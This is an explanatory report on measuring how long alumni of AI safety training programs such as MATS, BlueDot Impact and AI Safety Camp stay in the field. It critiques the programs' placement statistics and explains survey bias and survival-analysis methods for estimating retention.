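# How long alumni of AI safety training programs stay in the field, and why they leave

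## Training programs, their alumni and what counts as leaving the field

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Its technical branch includes measuring models' dangerous capabilities, studying how models work internally, and finding ways to control systems whose objectives may differ from their operators'. Its other main branch, AI governance, deals with laws, company safeguards and agreements between states. *About the Fellowship*, the prospectus for ERA's research program in Cambridge, England, adds a stream between the two that includes auditing AI systems and verifying how developers use computing power. The field's boundaries are open to dispute. AI Safety Camp, an online program for project teams, describes its purpose as ensuring that future AIs are "either reasonably safe or not built at all", so a campaign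 to halt AI development counts as AI safety work there.

Many people enter AI safety through field-building programs, which are courses, camps, fellowships and similar schemes meant to bring people into the field or prepare them for it. Organizers and funders judge these programs largely by how many alumni (people who completed the program) work in the field afterwards. Much less is known about how long those alumni stay, and no known program has published a long-run record of its alumni's individual careers.

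### Kinds of program

Introductory courses reach the most people and require the least commitment. The largest provider covered here is BlueDot Impact, a London nonprofit that has trained about 12,000 people. Its *AGI Strategy* course (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people at most tasks) takes 25 hours over five days or five weeks. Participants read and write for three hours at a time, then discuss the material online in groups of about eight. The course is free and serves professionals who want to redirect their skills, people already heading for safety jobs, and newcomers. BlueDot Impact also runs 30-hour courses on technical AI safety and on biosecurity. Some participants use a course like this to find out whether the field suits them, and someone who decides it doesn't hardly counts as having left the field.

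Part-time project programs come next in commitment. AI Safety Camp ran online for three months in early 2026, and its teams worked on projects chosen in advance. Team leaders needed some research experience (one year of a PhD was enough) and had to commit at least ten hours a week. In a fundraising appeal, AI Safety Camp reports that a growing number of early-career professionals want to test their fit for the field. SPAR, a similar program, takes anyone from undergraduates to working professionals for 5 to 20 hours a week. People can combine such programs with a job or a degree, and many repeat them. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers*, a guide on the forum LessWrong, warns that readers will probably need several in a row to get a first strong research result.

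Full-time research fellowships are closer to jobs. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, participants do mentored research for 40 hours a week over 12 weeks in Berkeley or London, and receive a $19,200 stipend plus housing and travel. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) brings fellows to London for three months on a salary of £12,000. Its *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* is open to both early-career people and experienced researchers or policy professionals, while its *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* is for people heading into operations, communications, policy engagement and other work outside research. ERA offers a ten-week fellowship in Cambridge with a £10,000 stipend, open to people at any career stage.

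The fellowships are formally open to nearly everyone but highly selective. The *Roadmap* guide estimates that full-time technical fellowships accept roughly 3% to 10% of applicants. It also suggests, from anecdotal evidence, that the median person accepted already has a first-author paper at a leading machine learning conference or something equivalent. Fellowship alumni were therefore well on their way to a research career before the program began. If a larger share of them than of BlueDot's alumni later work in the field, that alone is weak evidence that the fellowships helped more.

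It is also hard to say when a fellowship ends. MATS fellows can apply for an extension of 6 to 12 months, with funding that the program arranges. According to MATS (2026), about 75% of fellows continue into the extension, which accounts for about 60% of the total time fellows spend in the program. An evaluator who contacted a cohort four months after its first 12 weeks would find most members doing AI safety research, but still on funding that MATS had arranged. ERA also keeps some fellows on for six months or more.

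### Why length of stay matters

A program spends money on each participant once, and any contribution the participant makes to AI safety comes over the following years. AI Safety Camp estimated that $230,000 would cover stipends for more than 150 people at its eleventh camp, or about $1,500 each. The stipend alone at MATS is more than twelve times that.

Several models of program impact measure this benefit in researcher-years, where one researcher-year is a year of full-time safety research by one person. Suppose two MATS fellows each start a safety job on the day their fellowship ends. One quits after six months and the other stays five years. Counting only each fellow's $19,200 stipend, the program has paid $38,400 per researcher-year in the first case and $3,840 in the second. A survey three months after the fellowship would record both placements as equally successful.

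The sum is crude because it treats all years as equally valuable, though a researcher's fifth year is probably worth more than the first. It also ignores what would have happened to the same person without the program. If someone would have become a safety researcher anyway, few of their years in the field are due to the program, however long they stay.

### Measuring who stays

Retention is the share of people who entered AI safety work who are still in it after a stated time. Attrition means leaving AI safety work altogether, so changing employer or role within the field does not count.

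Suppose the program trains 100 people a year for two years. In each class, 80 people take jobs in AI safety straight away and 20 never do. Of those 80, 16 leave the field during their first year. Another 8 people from the older class leave during their second year. Today 56 members of the older class and 64 of the younger one work in AI safety.

Among those who entered, retention is 80% after one year (64 of 80) and 70% after two (56 of 80). The exit rate is the chance that someone still in the field leaves during the next year. Here it is 20% in the first year and 12.5% in the second, because 8 of the remaining 64 went. A survival curve, written S(t), plots the share of entrants still in the field t years after entry. It starts at 1, and each year's exits cut it down in proportion:

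S(2) = (1 − 0.20) × (1 − 0.125) = 0.70

The snapshot share is the share of all alumni, regardless of when they finished, who work in the field on the day of counting. For this program it is 120 out of 200, or 60%. Of the other 80, 40 left the field and 40 never joined it, but the snapshot share would also be 60% if all 80 had never joined. Programs nevertheless publish this kind of figure most readily. MATS, for example, reports that 75% of the alumni who finished before 2026 work in AI safety or security.

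The total length of stay is unknown for all 120 people still at work. It is at least two years for 56 of them and at least one year for the other 64. Statisticians call such records censored, because observation ended before the person left. *Survival Analysis Part I*, an introduction for medical researchers, explains how to use them. Its "hazard function" is the moment-by-moment version of the exit rate. The usual methods assume that censored people are as likely to leave as those who remain under observation. That may be true when a study reaches its closing date, but it is a much less safe assumption when alumni stop answering surveys, since people who have left AI safety have less reason to reply.

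### Leaving an employer, a role or the field

Only some apparent departures from the field are attrition. A safety researcher who resigns may be joining another safety organization. One who stays with the same employer may have moved from research to management, or out of safety work entirely. A program's missing alumni may include people who never got a first job in the field.

American school statistics offer a model for separating such events. The National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), a federal agency, sorts teachers into "stayers", "movers" and "leavers". NCES's *Eight Percent of Public School Teachers Left Teaching in 2021* found that 84% of public school teachers were at the same school a year later, 8% had moved to another school and 8% had left the profession. NCES also reports that 6% of private school teachers moved and 12% left. Total turnover was nearly the same in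 the two sectors, at 16% and 18%, but private school teachers were 50% more likely to leave teaching, so turnover at a single employer is a poor guide to losses from a field.

A change of role needs its own category. The Office for Education Policy, which tracks teachers in Arkansas, separates "switchers", who leave the classroom for another kind of post, from "exiters". Together they made up about 12.8% of the state's teachers in its latest figures. An AI safety researcher who goes on to run a fellowship is a switcher, having left research but not the field. Education Next's *Are Teachers Abandoning Teaching?* leaves movers out and estimates that 7.6% of American teachers quit the profession over 12 months, which is an exit rate as defined above.

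ERA's *Alumni outcomes* profiles a 2023 fellow who went on to a research post at GovAI and now works on AI governance at Microsoft. Whether she has left the field depends on whether governance work inside a large technology company counts as AI safety, and reasonable people would disagree about that. ERA still places her at GovAI in the list of alumni and employers that accompanies her profile, so a count based on that list would miss her move.

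Never entering the field is the hardest event to define, because people don't agree on when entry begins. *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes "fellowship hopping", in which people move from one fellowship to the next, mostly while applying for jobs that are hard to get. A reader replied that some capable candidates eventually get discouraged and find work elsewhere because they need a job. If a full-time fellowship counts as a research position, as the *Roadmap* guide more or less holds, someone who does this after three fellowships worked in AI safety for most of a year and then left. If only a job counts, that person never entered. Only the first definition adds to attrition, but the snapshot share is the same under both.

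### Where people go

Alumni who are not in AI safety jobs may be in any of several places:

- Capabilities work, whose main aim is to make AI systems more powerful. At a frontier AI company, one that trains the most capable general models (Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI are examples), this can mean no more than a transfer between teams.
- Another cause, such as animal welfare or global health. Biosecurity is a borderline case, since both BlueDot and MATS now include it in their programs.
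- Ordinary employment, for example in software or consulting, with no particular link to AI risk.
- Study. A doctorate on a safety topic is a continuation of the work, and a law degree may be preparation for governance, so the subject matters more than the student status.
- Unemployment, often between one grant or contract and the next. At the time nobody can tell whether this is a pause or an exit.
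- Another fellowship, which may count as work in the field or as a sign of not having got into it yet.

A count of who remains doesn't distinguish between kinds of departure, though they affect a program's value very differently. A former fellow who writes payroll software no longer contributes to AI safety, whereas one who helps train stronger models may, in the view of many safety researchers, be adding to the problem.

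### One career, three dates of leaving

Even with a full employment history, the date someone left the field depends on how leaving is defined. In studies of academic careers, that definition depends heavily on the available data. *Quantifying Attrition in Science* (2024), which follows scientists in 38 countries, counts them as having left science when they stop publishing, because no worldwide data exist on who leaves academic employment. *Mapping the gender attrition gap in academic psychology* (2025) counts people as having left after five years without a publication and dates the exit to the year of their last paper. Its data run to July 2024, so it treats anyone who published after 2018 as censored.

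Nora, an invented researcher, completes a three-month fellowship in March 2021 and does independent safety research on a grant from April 2021 to March 2022. The grant is not renewed, and she spends the next nine months unemployed and applying for jobs. In January 2023 she joins the safety team of a frontier AI company. In July 2024 she transfers to a team that trains the company's new models, and she is still there at the end of 2025. The last paper from her time in safety comes out in February 2025.

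| Rule for leaving | Nora's date of leaving | Length of stay, from April 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| More than six months without paid safety work | End of March 2022 | 1 year |
| End of her last job whose main aim was safety | End of June 2024 | 3 years 3 months |
| Last safety paper before a five-year gap | February 2025 | 3 years 10 months |

The six-month rule is quick to apply and identifies people whose funding has run out, but it counts Nora as having left the field nine months before she starts a safety job. The publication rule can be applied without contacting her, but it counts her as in the field for months after she has begun training models, and nobody could confirm the date before 2030. The June 2024 date is the most useful for estimating a program's impact, provided that the evaluator subtracts the nine months without work, which leaves two and a half researcher-years after the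 fellowship.

Most surveys would record none of this history. A survey in June 2022 would show Nora outside the field, and one a year later would show her back in it. By the end of 2025, an evaluator who looked only at her employer's name might well count her as still working in AI safety.

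## What the programs report about where alumni work

Programs publish two kinds of figures about their alumni. One is a snapshot share, the percentage working in AI safety on a particular day. The other is the percentage who have ever taken a job in the field, or who have one lined up when the program ends. The best-known figures for research fellowships are all close to 80%, but they cover different groups of people and define AI safety work differently, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

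### Shares near 80%

The most fully described of these figures comes from a survey that MATS ran in early to mid 2024. It covered the first four programs, held between winter 2021–22 and summer 2023. The 72 people who replied were 46% of the alumni, which implies a total of about 157. Some had finished only months earlier and others about two years earlier, but MATS combined the four groups' answers, so the results don't show whether the earliest alumni were less likely to be in the field than the latest.

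Of the 72 respondents, who classified their own work, 49% said they had a job or internship in AI alignment or control, which is research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend and on containing those that don't. Another 29% said they did alignment research independently. MATS added the two groups to get 78%, or 56 people, but counting only jobs and internships would give 49%. The independent group could include both people working full-time on grants and people doing a few hours of research a week between job applications.

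The respondents' descriptions of their work show how hard the sorting was. One was in the first year of graduate school and continuing research begun at MATS. Another was working on a project at AI Safety Camp and had just finished an introductory fellowship elsewhere. A third was a postdoc in an unrelated subject and thought about alignment in their spare time. The categories may also have been too narrow, since they refer to alignment and control research. One respondent planned to continue working on AI policy in the US government, which many people would count as AI safety work although it isn't alignment research. Some of the 22% who chose neither of the two main categories may therefore have been in the field by a broader definition. Only 1.4% of all respondents said they worked on capabilities.

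The survey's hiring questions suggest that many respondents who said they were "working" had not taken a new job since the program. In that time, 54% of respondents, or about 39 people, had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews. Of those who gave details, 64% had accepted an offer. If the same share held for all 39, about 25 people had taken a job of some kind, fewer than the 35 who said they were working or interning in alignment or control. Doctoral students, founders of new organizations and people who returned to an earlier job could account for the difference.

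Nobody knows what the roughly 85 alumni who didn't respond were doing, so the true share could be much higher or lower. At least one respondent was drifting away, and wrote that MATS had made them feel out of place in the AI safety community and had slowed their interest and involvement. Others who felt the same had little reason to fill in a long form about their progress since the program.

When a reader asked how many alumni worked at AI companies, MATS replied that it was researching each person's employer separately from the survey, since that information is usually public. About a year and a half later, in announcements for the summer 2026 program, Eric Dhan, who works in operations at MATS, wrote that 80% of alumni who finished before 2025 were working directly in AI safety or security, and that 10% had co-founded AI safety startups that were still active. Dhan didn't say how many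 people the percentages were based on or how the figures were obtained.

The new figure cannot show whether the people in the survey stayed, because it adds everyone who finished in 2024 and because "safety or security" covers more jobs than "alignment or control". It is also unclear whether independent researchers still count. The figure could therefore have risen from 78% to 80% even if many people in the first four groups had left, or if none had.

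The 80% in Dhan's version covers only alumni who finished before 2025. In another announcement for the same program, MATS wrote without that limit that about 80% of alumni now work directly in AI safety or security, and gave a total of 446 fellows over four years. That total includes people who took part in 2025, so multiplying the two figures, which gives about 357 people, may not accurately show how many work in the field.

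MATS's more recent figure, 75% of those who finished before 2026, could be lower than the earlier 80% because alumni left the field, or because it includes a new class, fewer of whom had entered the field. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 300 people finished before 2025 and 100 finished during 2025. The 80% figure would put 240 of the older group in the field, and the 75% figure, a few months later, would put 300 of all 400 there. If all 240 stayed, then 60 of the 100 newcomers had entered. If 30 of the 240 left, or one in eight, then 90 of the newcomers had entered. Both cases produce the same two published percentages.

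### One dataset across nine fellowships

For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, a summer project probably done in 2025, Christopher Clay examined 647 LinkedIn profiles of people who had taken part in nine fellowships. Clay estimated that about 80% of these alumni were working in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits. Clay chose "late-stage" fellowships, meaning those that could lead directly to a job. Of the profiles, 218 came from MATS, 118 from GovAI, 84 from ERA, and the rest from Pivotal, Talos Network, Apart Labs, PIBBS, Tarbell and IAPS.

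This is the broadest count of where fellowship alumni work, but the employment share is its weakest part. Clay used AI tools to extract the data and then judged by eye whether each person worked in AI safety. When a reader surprised by the high share asked about the definition, Clay replied that there was no formal one. Clay expects the result to be roughly right but calls it directional. Without a written rule, a second person repeating the count might get a different answer. For example, they might classify differently a government official who spends a third of the week on AI, or a journalist who came through Tarbell and now covers technology companies.

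The 647 include people who were still in a fellowship, and who therefore do AI safety work by almost any definition until the program ends. The count also covers only people who mention the fellowship on LinkedIn. Clay estimates that they are between a third and a half of all alumni, which implies a total of roughly 1,300 to 1,900. People who stay in the field have a professional reason to list an AI safety fellowship. Someone who has moved to a bank or a software company has less reason to, though they may still list it because a selective research post looks good there too. This probably inflates the 80%, but nobody has measured by how much.

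Clay found it somewhat reassuring that MATS's own figure was about the same. The two figures are not independent, because a third of Clay's profiles belong to MATS participants. If 80% of those participants were in the field, an overall figure of 80% means that 80% of the other 429 people were too. Clay agreed with a reader that it would be surprising if all the fellowships did as well as MATS.

In reply to another reader, Clay estimated that 4.5% of the 647, or about 30 people, worked at frontier AI companies outside explicit safety teams. This group may include people who don't do capabilities work, such as lawyers, policy staff and security engineers. Some of the 30 may be among the 80% counted as in the field. If all of them were, and an evaluator decided that none did safety work, the share in the field would fall to about 75%.

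The figures on repeat fellowships are firmer, since they depend on entries that people made on their own profiles. Of the 647, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. Eighty had done one before the fellowship for which Clay counted them and 72 (11.1%) had done one afterwards, so at least 13 people had done both. The pattern differs between programs:

| Fellowship | Profiles | Another fellowship before | Another fellowship after |
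|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| Talos Network | 62 | 17.7% | 19.4% |
| Apart Labs | 52 | 11.5% | 17.3% |

Clay thought the 11.1% was a sign of inefficiency, because none of these fellowships is meant to be much more senior than the others. A reader replied that a fellowship is in effect funding and mentorship for a career change, and that some people need six months of it instead of three. The true numbers are probably higher because, as Clay notes, people are less likely to list the less competitive programs.

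When someone completes two fellowships, both programs can also count the same person as a success. Someone who went from ERA to GovAI and then found a job raises the snapshot share of both, so adding the programs' totals to estimate the number of people in the field would count some people more than once.

### A count at the start and another two years later

BlueDot Impact's follow-up of its 2022 AI alignment course covers people who were much less selected than the fellows, and it includes a baseline. BlueDot received 450 applications and admitted 342 people. From their résumés, their LinkedIn profiles and what they wrote about their experience and plans, it judged that 18 of them (5%) were already working on AI safety. Two years later it searched LinkedIn, personal websites and blog posts for signs that any of the 342 were doing work motivated by AI safety, and it sent out a survey in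 January 2024. It concluded that 123 were then working on AI safety roughly full-time. BlueDot gives this as 37%, but 123 out of 342 is 36%.

The gap between BlueDot's low share and MATS's 80% is weak evidence about retention. BlueDot divided by everyone it admitted, including people who never turned up, because it had no reliable record of who attended in 2022. Many of those who did attend had no plan to change jobs immediately. The count may also have missed people who work in the field but did not answer the survey and have no online record of that work. However, BlueDot identified who was in the field from an application form in 2022 and from a search for signs of interest in 2024. If the second method was looser, part of the growth came from the change in method.

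Growth from 18 to 123 means there were 105 more entries than exits, but there could have been any number of exits. The table gives three invented histories that all end with BlueDot's 123, assuming nobody entered or left more than once.

| | No exits | 30 exits | 75 exits |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the field at the start | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Entered during the two years | 105 | 135 | 180 |
| Ever in the field | 123 | 153 | 198 |
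| In the field in January 2024 | 123 | 123 | 123 |
| Share of those ever in the field who were still there | 100% | 80% | 62% |

Someone who took a safety job in late 2022 and left it in the summer of 2023 would be outside the field at both counts, so BlueDot's figures don't distinguish that person from an alum who never worked in the field.

BlueDot's explanation of the 105 hints that all of the original 18 stayed for two years. In their applications, 20 of the 105 had shown no interest in an AI safety career, and 85 had wanted one but were not yet active. This breakdown treats the 105 as particular people who entered the field after the course. If they are, the other 18 of the 123 must be the same 18 who were in the field at the start. BlueDot does not say this, and may have just subtracted 18 from 123 to get the 105. Even if all 18 did stay, the group is small. If the true chance of leaving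 over the two years were 15%, a group of 18 would still have no departures about once in 19 times.

BlueDot could settle this from the records it used by reporting how many of the 18 were still in the field. For the newcomers, it would also need the dates of their jobs. Its more recent claim that 25% of graduates land "impactful roles" within six months doesn't show how long they stay in those roles.

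### Publications as a substitute for job histories

AI Safety Camp paid a consultancy, Arb Research, for an outside assessment, which was published in 2024. Arb's directors were alumni of the camp, though Sam Holton, who led the work, investigated independently of them. Holton used a survey of participants and a search for publications by people who had attended the fourth, fifth and sixth camps.

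Of the survey's 24 respondents, 17 (71%) worked in AI safety or had side projects in it. Arb uses a total of 249 participants elsewhere, so about one in ten answered. This is the loosest criterion in any of the published counts, because it includes people whose only AI safety work is a side project. With so few respondents, reclassifying two people would change the share by about eight percentage points.

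The publication search covered 101 people and did not depend on their replying. It gave very different results according to what Arb counted:

- 67 had written something related to AI or AI safety, including posts on LessWrong.
- 48 had a publication in one of those subjects.
- 21 had no such publication before the camp and at least one afterwards, leaving out their camp project and anything that followed from it.
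- 8 of those 21 also had no earlier research experience in AI or a related field, and had plausibly changed career because of the camp.

Arb wanted to know how many new researchers the camp had produced, so it made sense not to credit the camp for its own project reports or for people who were already researchers. But a first publication is at best evidence that someone entered the field. Arb's test would count a participant who published a paper eight months after the camp and then took a job in advertising. It would also keep counting that person permanently, because the total includes everyone who has ever published. It would miss a participant who joined a company's safety team, where the research stays internal, and never published anything.

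A paper can also appear long after its author has left the field, and Arb counted publications on AI in general, not just AI safety, so a paper about making models more capable could qualify. Publications are an even less reliable measure for people in policy, operations or management, who may have long careers in the field without publishing research. Even among MATS alumni, who come to do research, only 68% had published alignment work during or after the program when MATS surveyed them, and the most common form was a LessWrong post.

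Publication records could still provide some evidence of whether alumni stay in the field if an evaluator applied the five-year rule from studies of academic careers, but most AI safety programs are too young for that rule.

### Jobs at the end of a program

Some programs report only what participants planned to do next when they left. ARENA is a five-week course in London that teaches machine learning skills for AI safety work. On the last day of its eighth round, in June 2026, it surveyed all 26 people who completed the round. Six had full-time safety jobs due to start within four months. Another six were in a hiring process, eight were applying, five planned to apply later, and one intended to work on the overlap between AI safety and biosecurity.

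Six of the 26 ARENA participants had jobs lined up, but all six had received their offers before the course began. Eight of the 26 were already in AI safety work or fellowships when they arrived. ARENA states when the offers came, which few programs do, and its figures show how a program can report good employment numbers for people it did not help find jobs. Other participants were in six hiring processes, and ARENA credits two of these to contacts made during the course.

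At the end of an earlier round of ARENA, four participants said they had offers to start or continue full-time technical safety work, and 23 said they were applying or planned to. These answers describe offers and plans, so they don't show who went on to work in the field or for how long. MATS has collected later data on one group, following up with 18 people from its spring 2024 extension about five months after the program.

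Anthropic runs a four-month fellowship in which its researchers supervise outside engineers and scientists. More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025. In its autumn 2026 call for applicants, Anthropic wrote that over 35% of past fellows had joined the company to work full-time on AI safety. It added that many more had gone to safety jobs elsewhere but gave no number, so 35% is a lower bound on the share who entered the field.

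Anthropic wrote in an earlier advertisement that over 40% of fellows had received a full-time offer. That figure is higher, but it counts offers, which some fellows may have declined. The two percentages may also cover different groups, so the gap between them does not show how many declined. Neither figure would change if a former fellow took a job at Anthropic and left after three months. Since the first fellows finished around the middle of 2025, none could have held such a job for much more than a year.

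LASR Labs, a research program in London, advertises that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security. "Gone on to" has the same ambiguity, because it includes everyone who entered the field, whether or not they are still there.

Other programs say where some alumni work without giving the share who work in the field. ERA has supported more than 200 fellows and lists 27 who work on reducing risks from advanced AI, at places such as the UK AI Security Institute, the RAND Corporation and Apollo Research. ERA presents these 27 as a selection, so they can't be used to calculate the share of fellows who stayed in the field. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Applied Track* describes alumni in influential roles in governments, AI companies, think tanks and universities. These examples show where a career in the field can lead, but not how many alumni have left it.

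### The figures side by side

| Source | Who is in the denominator | Time since the program | Method | Test | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, 2024 | 72 respondents, 46% of alumni of the first four programs | Months to about two years | Survey | Job or internship in alignment or control, or independent research | 78% (49% without independent researchers) |
| Dhan, for MATS, winter 2025–26 | Alumni who finished before 2025, number not given | About a year or more | Not given | Works directly in AI safety or security | 80% |
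| Clay, probably 2025 | 647 current and former fellows | None to several years | LinkedIn profiles | Clay's judgment, no written rule | About 80% |
| BlueDot Impact, 2024 | All 342 people admitted in 2022 | About two years after admission | Online search and survey | Roughly full-time AI safety work | 36%, up from 5% |
| Arb Research, 2024, survey | 24 respondents from AI Safety Camp | Varies | Survey | Work or a side project in AI safety | 71% |
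| Arb Research, 2024, publications | 101 participants in three camps | Varies | Publication search | First publication on AI or AI safety came after the camp | 21% |
| ARENA, June 2026 | 26 people who completed the course | None | Survey on the last day | Full-time safety job starting within four months | 23% |
| Anthropic, autumn 2026 | Fellows from past groups, number not given | Little more than a year at most | Not given | Joined Anthropic for full-time safety work | Over 35% |

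None of these figures shows how long alumni stay in the field. To calculate that, an evaluator needs the date each person entered the field and either the date they left or the last date they were known to be there. LinkedIn profiles usually give the start and end of each job. Clay lists retention one, two and three years after a fellowship among the questions the dataset could answer, and access to the dataset is available on request.

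MATS has the most alumni of the nine fellowships and is looking for someone to do similar work. Its *Impact Analyst* (2026), a job advertisement from September, describes the organization's understanding of its own impact as "still more qualitative than it should be". The analyst will decide what data MATS collects about fellows' careers and how often, check the data against the judgment of informed evaluators, and combine the older records.

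## How the method of counting changes the result

An evaluator can find out what alumni are doing by asking them, matching their names or email addresses against other records, or looking them up one at a time. Surveys tend to overstate the share still in the field, because people who have left have less reason to answer. Matching tends to understate it, because anyone who changes email address or stops attending events appears to have left. Looking people up is slower and usually more accurate, but an out-of-date staff page can make someone who has left appear to be still in the field, and an evaluator who assumes that everyone they can't find has left will count too many exits.

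### What the missing answers could hide

The 2024 MATS survey covered roughly 157 alumni. Of the 72 who answered, 56 (78%) counted as in the field. If none of the 85 who didn't answer were in the field, the true share was 36% (56 of 157). If all of them were, it was 90% (141 of 157).

The same calculation works for any survey. Let r be the fraction of alumni who answer, p the fraction of respondents in the field, and q the fraction of non-respondents in the field. Then

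true share = r × p + (1 − r) × q

A survey measures the response rate, r, and the share of respondents still in the field, p, but not the share of nonrespondents still in the field, q, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The lowest and highest possible shares for all alumni are therefore 1 − r apart, which here is 54 percentage points, whatever the respondents say. The gap would be the same for a program with 10,000 alumni and the same response rate. The bounds also assume that respondents describe their work accurately. If only the 35 people with jobs or internships count, the true share is between 22% and 76%.

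The problem usually gets worse with time. CRAC's *Towards Systematic Tracking of Researcher Careers* (2024), a review by a British careers research center, reports that Australia's national graduate surveys have response rates of around 45% a few months after graduation and 20% three years later. A British survey of people who had earned doctorates about seven years earlier reached only 4% of them. Half of those reached worked in academia, so by the formula above, the true share could have been anything from 2% to 98%.

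MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 responses. MATS (2026) warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to reply, and treats the results as an upper bound. If the survey went to most of the 446 fellows MATS has counted, little more than a quarter answered. The employment results are also hard to interpret. The table lists between 83% and 100% of respondents in each of nine cohorts as working at an AI safety organization, and between 50% and 100% as working at a frontier AI company, so many people must be in both categories. The written summary gives a different range for AI safety organizations, "50–80%+".

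### Whether people who have left answer less often

Evidence from other professions suggests that leavers are less likely to answer surveys, but the size of the gap varies widely. It can be measured directly for American teachers because NCES asks schools about each teacher's status before surveying the teachers. According to NCES's *Digest of Education Statistics* (2016), 50.3% of current public school teachers answered the 2012–13 follow-up survey, compared with 45.6% of former teachers. NCES seems to expect such a gap, as *2024-25 TFS Incentives Change Request* (Merlin, 2025) proposed offering non-respondents a $10 gift card if the response rate fell below 64.5% among current teachers or 58% among former ones.

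The gap in response rates was much larger in *Continuing the conversation*, a survey of Dutch gynecologists, where 20% of working members of the professional society responded (313 of 1,538) but only 9% of retired members did (25 of 287). The questions were about the effects of distressing events at work, which may have seemed less relevant to retired members. Retirement is also different from a change of career. In another Dutch survey, *Physicians' norms and attitudes towards substance use in colleague physicians*, response rates were similar, at 49% for retired doctors and 47% for full-time ones. However, those doctors all belonged to a standing survey panel, and the retired ones had stayed on it after retiring.

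Applying these gaps to the MATS survey gives a sense of how far 78% could be from the truth:

| Assumption about who answered | Share of all 157 alumni in the field |
|---|---|
| Everyone in the field answered | 36% |
| People outside the field answered less, by the ratio among Dutch gynecologists | 60% |
| People outside the field answered less, by the ratio among American teachers | 76% |
| Both groups answered equally often | 78% |
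| Everyone outside the field answered | 90% |

The extremes are unlikely. The true share would be as low as 50% only if about 71% of the alumni in the field had answered, compared with 20% of the rest. That gap in response rates is larger than the one among the gynecologists, but it is not implausible for a long questionnaire about progress in AI safety.

Some researchers who study alumni expect the same bias but have not measured it. *Twenty years of university-graduated osteopaths in Belgium* had a response rate of 56.3% and suggests that career changes might be undercounted, because graduates who felt close to the university had probably answered more often. Lambert, Miller and Dumford are more optimistic in *Lower Response Rates on Alumni Surveys Might Not Mean Lower Response Representativeness*, which compared arts alumni who answered a survey in 2010 with members of the same graduating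 classes who had answered a student survey years earlier. But alumni who answer can resemble their class in age, sex and background and still be much more likely than their classmates to have stayed in the arts.

Late replies could provide some evidence about MATS's own alumni, since people who answer only after several reminders are probably more like those who never answer. MATS mentions two alumni working on capabilities who first completed the survey in September 2024, too late for the statistics. Adding only these two would raise the capabilities share from 1.4% to 4.1%, but MATS considers that figure misleading because it would still leave out several other alumni who replied late. If MATS published all the late replies, readers could see whether late respondents were less likely to be in the field.

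### Matching people across records

The clearest examples of matching come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to help others. Many people have entered AI safety from this movement. Peter Wildeford (then Peter Hurford) used the EA Survey, a recurring survey of people who identify with effective altruism, to estimate how many stay in the movement.

Hurford first looked for repeated email addresses. Of the people who gave an address in the 2017 survey, 27% gave the same one in 2018. Of those who gave an address in 2015, 16% reappeared in 2017 and 15% in 2018. People who switched addresses, didn't give one or skipped a survey looked the same as people who had left the movement.

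This seems to have happened often. If only 27% of people really stayed each year, about 2% of the 2015 group would have been left after three years (0.27 × 0.27 × 0.27), but 15% reappeared. The share also hardly changed between 2017 and 2018. A likely explanation is that a minority of members fill in the survey regularly and always use the same address, so the method mostly measures that habit.

Hurford's other method compares totals without identifying anyone. Hurford counted the people in the 2018 survey who said they had joined the movement by 2015, and compared that with the number who had answered the 2015 survey. From this and a similar comparison for 2014, Hurford estimated that about 60% of people stay for four to five years.

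A group cannot lose 73% of its members in one year and only 40% in four, so at least one estimate must be badly wrong. Hurford considers the four-year estimate, that 60% stayed, more accurate. But someone who joined in 2013, ignored the 2015 survey and answered in 2018 would hide someone else's departure. A reader pointed out that early members can also skip later surveys, perhaps because they get tired of them, which would make 60% too low. The estimate also depends on how widely the organizers publicize each survey. If the 2018 survey had reached a 20% larger share of the movement than the 2015 one, correcting for that would cut the estimate from 60% to 50%.

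Even a perfect count would only measure who still identifies with effective altruism. A researcher who leaves AI safety for a software company may keep answering the EA Survey for years, and someone who loses interest in the movement may stay in an AI safety job.

Official records wrongly count fewer people as having left a field when everyone in it has a permanent identifier. British doctors, for example, have a registration number that lets a national database follow them through medical school and training, according to CRAC. AI safety has no such register. Academics can use an ORCID, a personal code attached to their publications, but CRAC notes that people outside universities rarely do. Tracking alumni by ORCID would therefore tend to miss those who had moved to companies and governments, many of whom may still work on AI safety.

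### Looking people up one at a time

Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs conferences and an online forum for the movement, tried both matching and manual searches on the same 129 people, who had attended an online conference in 2020 and had said they worked for an effective altruism organization. West searched for them in the center's other records, mostly by email address. In 2021, 57% had attended an event and 40% had read a forum post while logged in. 70% appeared in at least one set of records when West also counted a survey, donations and online courses.

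That left 39 people who seemed to have gone. West looked each of them up on LinkedIn and their employers' websites:

| Result | People |
|---|---|
| Still in the job they had given when applying to the conference | 16 |
| Known to West personally as still involved | 8 |
| In a new job that West judged to be effective altruism work | 5 |
| Had left their employer and not started another such job | 6 |
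| Had never been employed by such an organization, for example volunteers | 3 |
| No information found | 1 |

In the manual check, six of the 129 (4.7%) seemed to have left over roughly a year, a retention rate of 95.3%. Matching alone would have given an exit rate more than six times as high. If those rates continued for five years, 79% of the group would remain according to the manual check but only 17% according to the matching.

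West's 95.3% is probably too high as a measure of how many people stayed in their line of work. West counted 90 people as retained without checking their jobs, because they had done something like attend an event or read a post. Some of them may have quit their jobs but kept up an interest. Of the 35 people whom West traced and who had been employed in the work, six (17%) had left. The 90 were still active in the movement, so they probably left their jobs less often than that, and the exit rate from this kind of work is probably between 5% and 17%.

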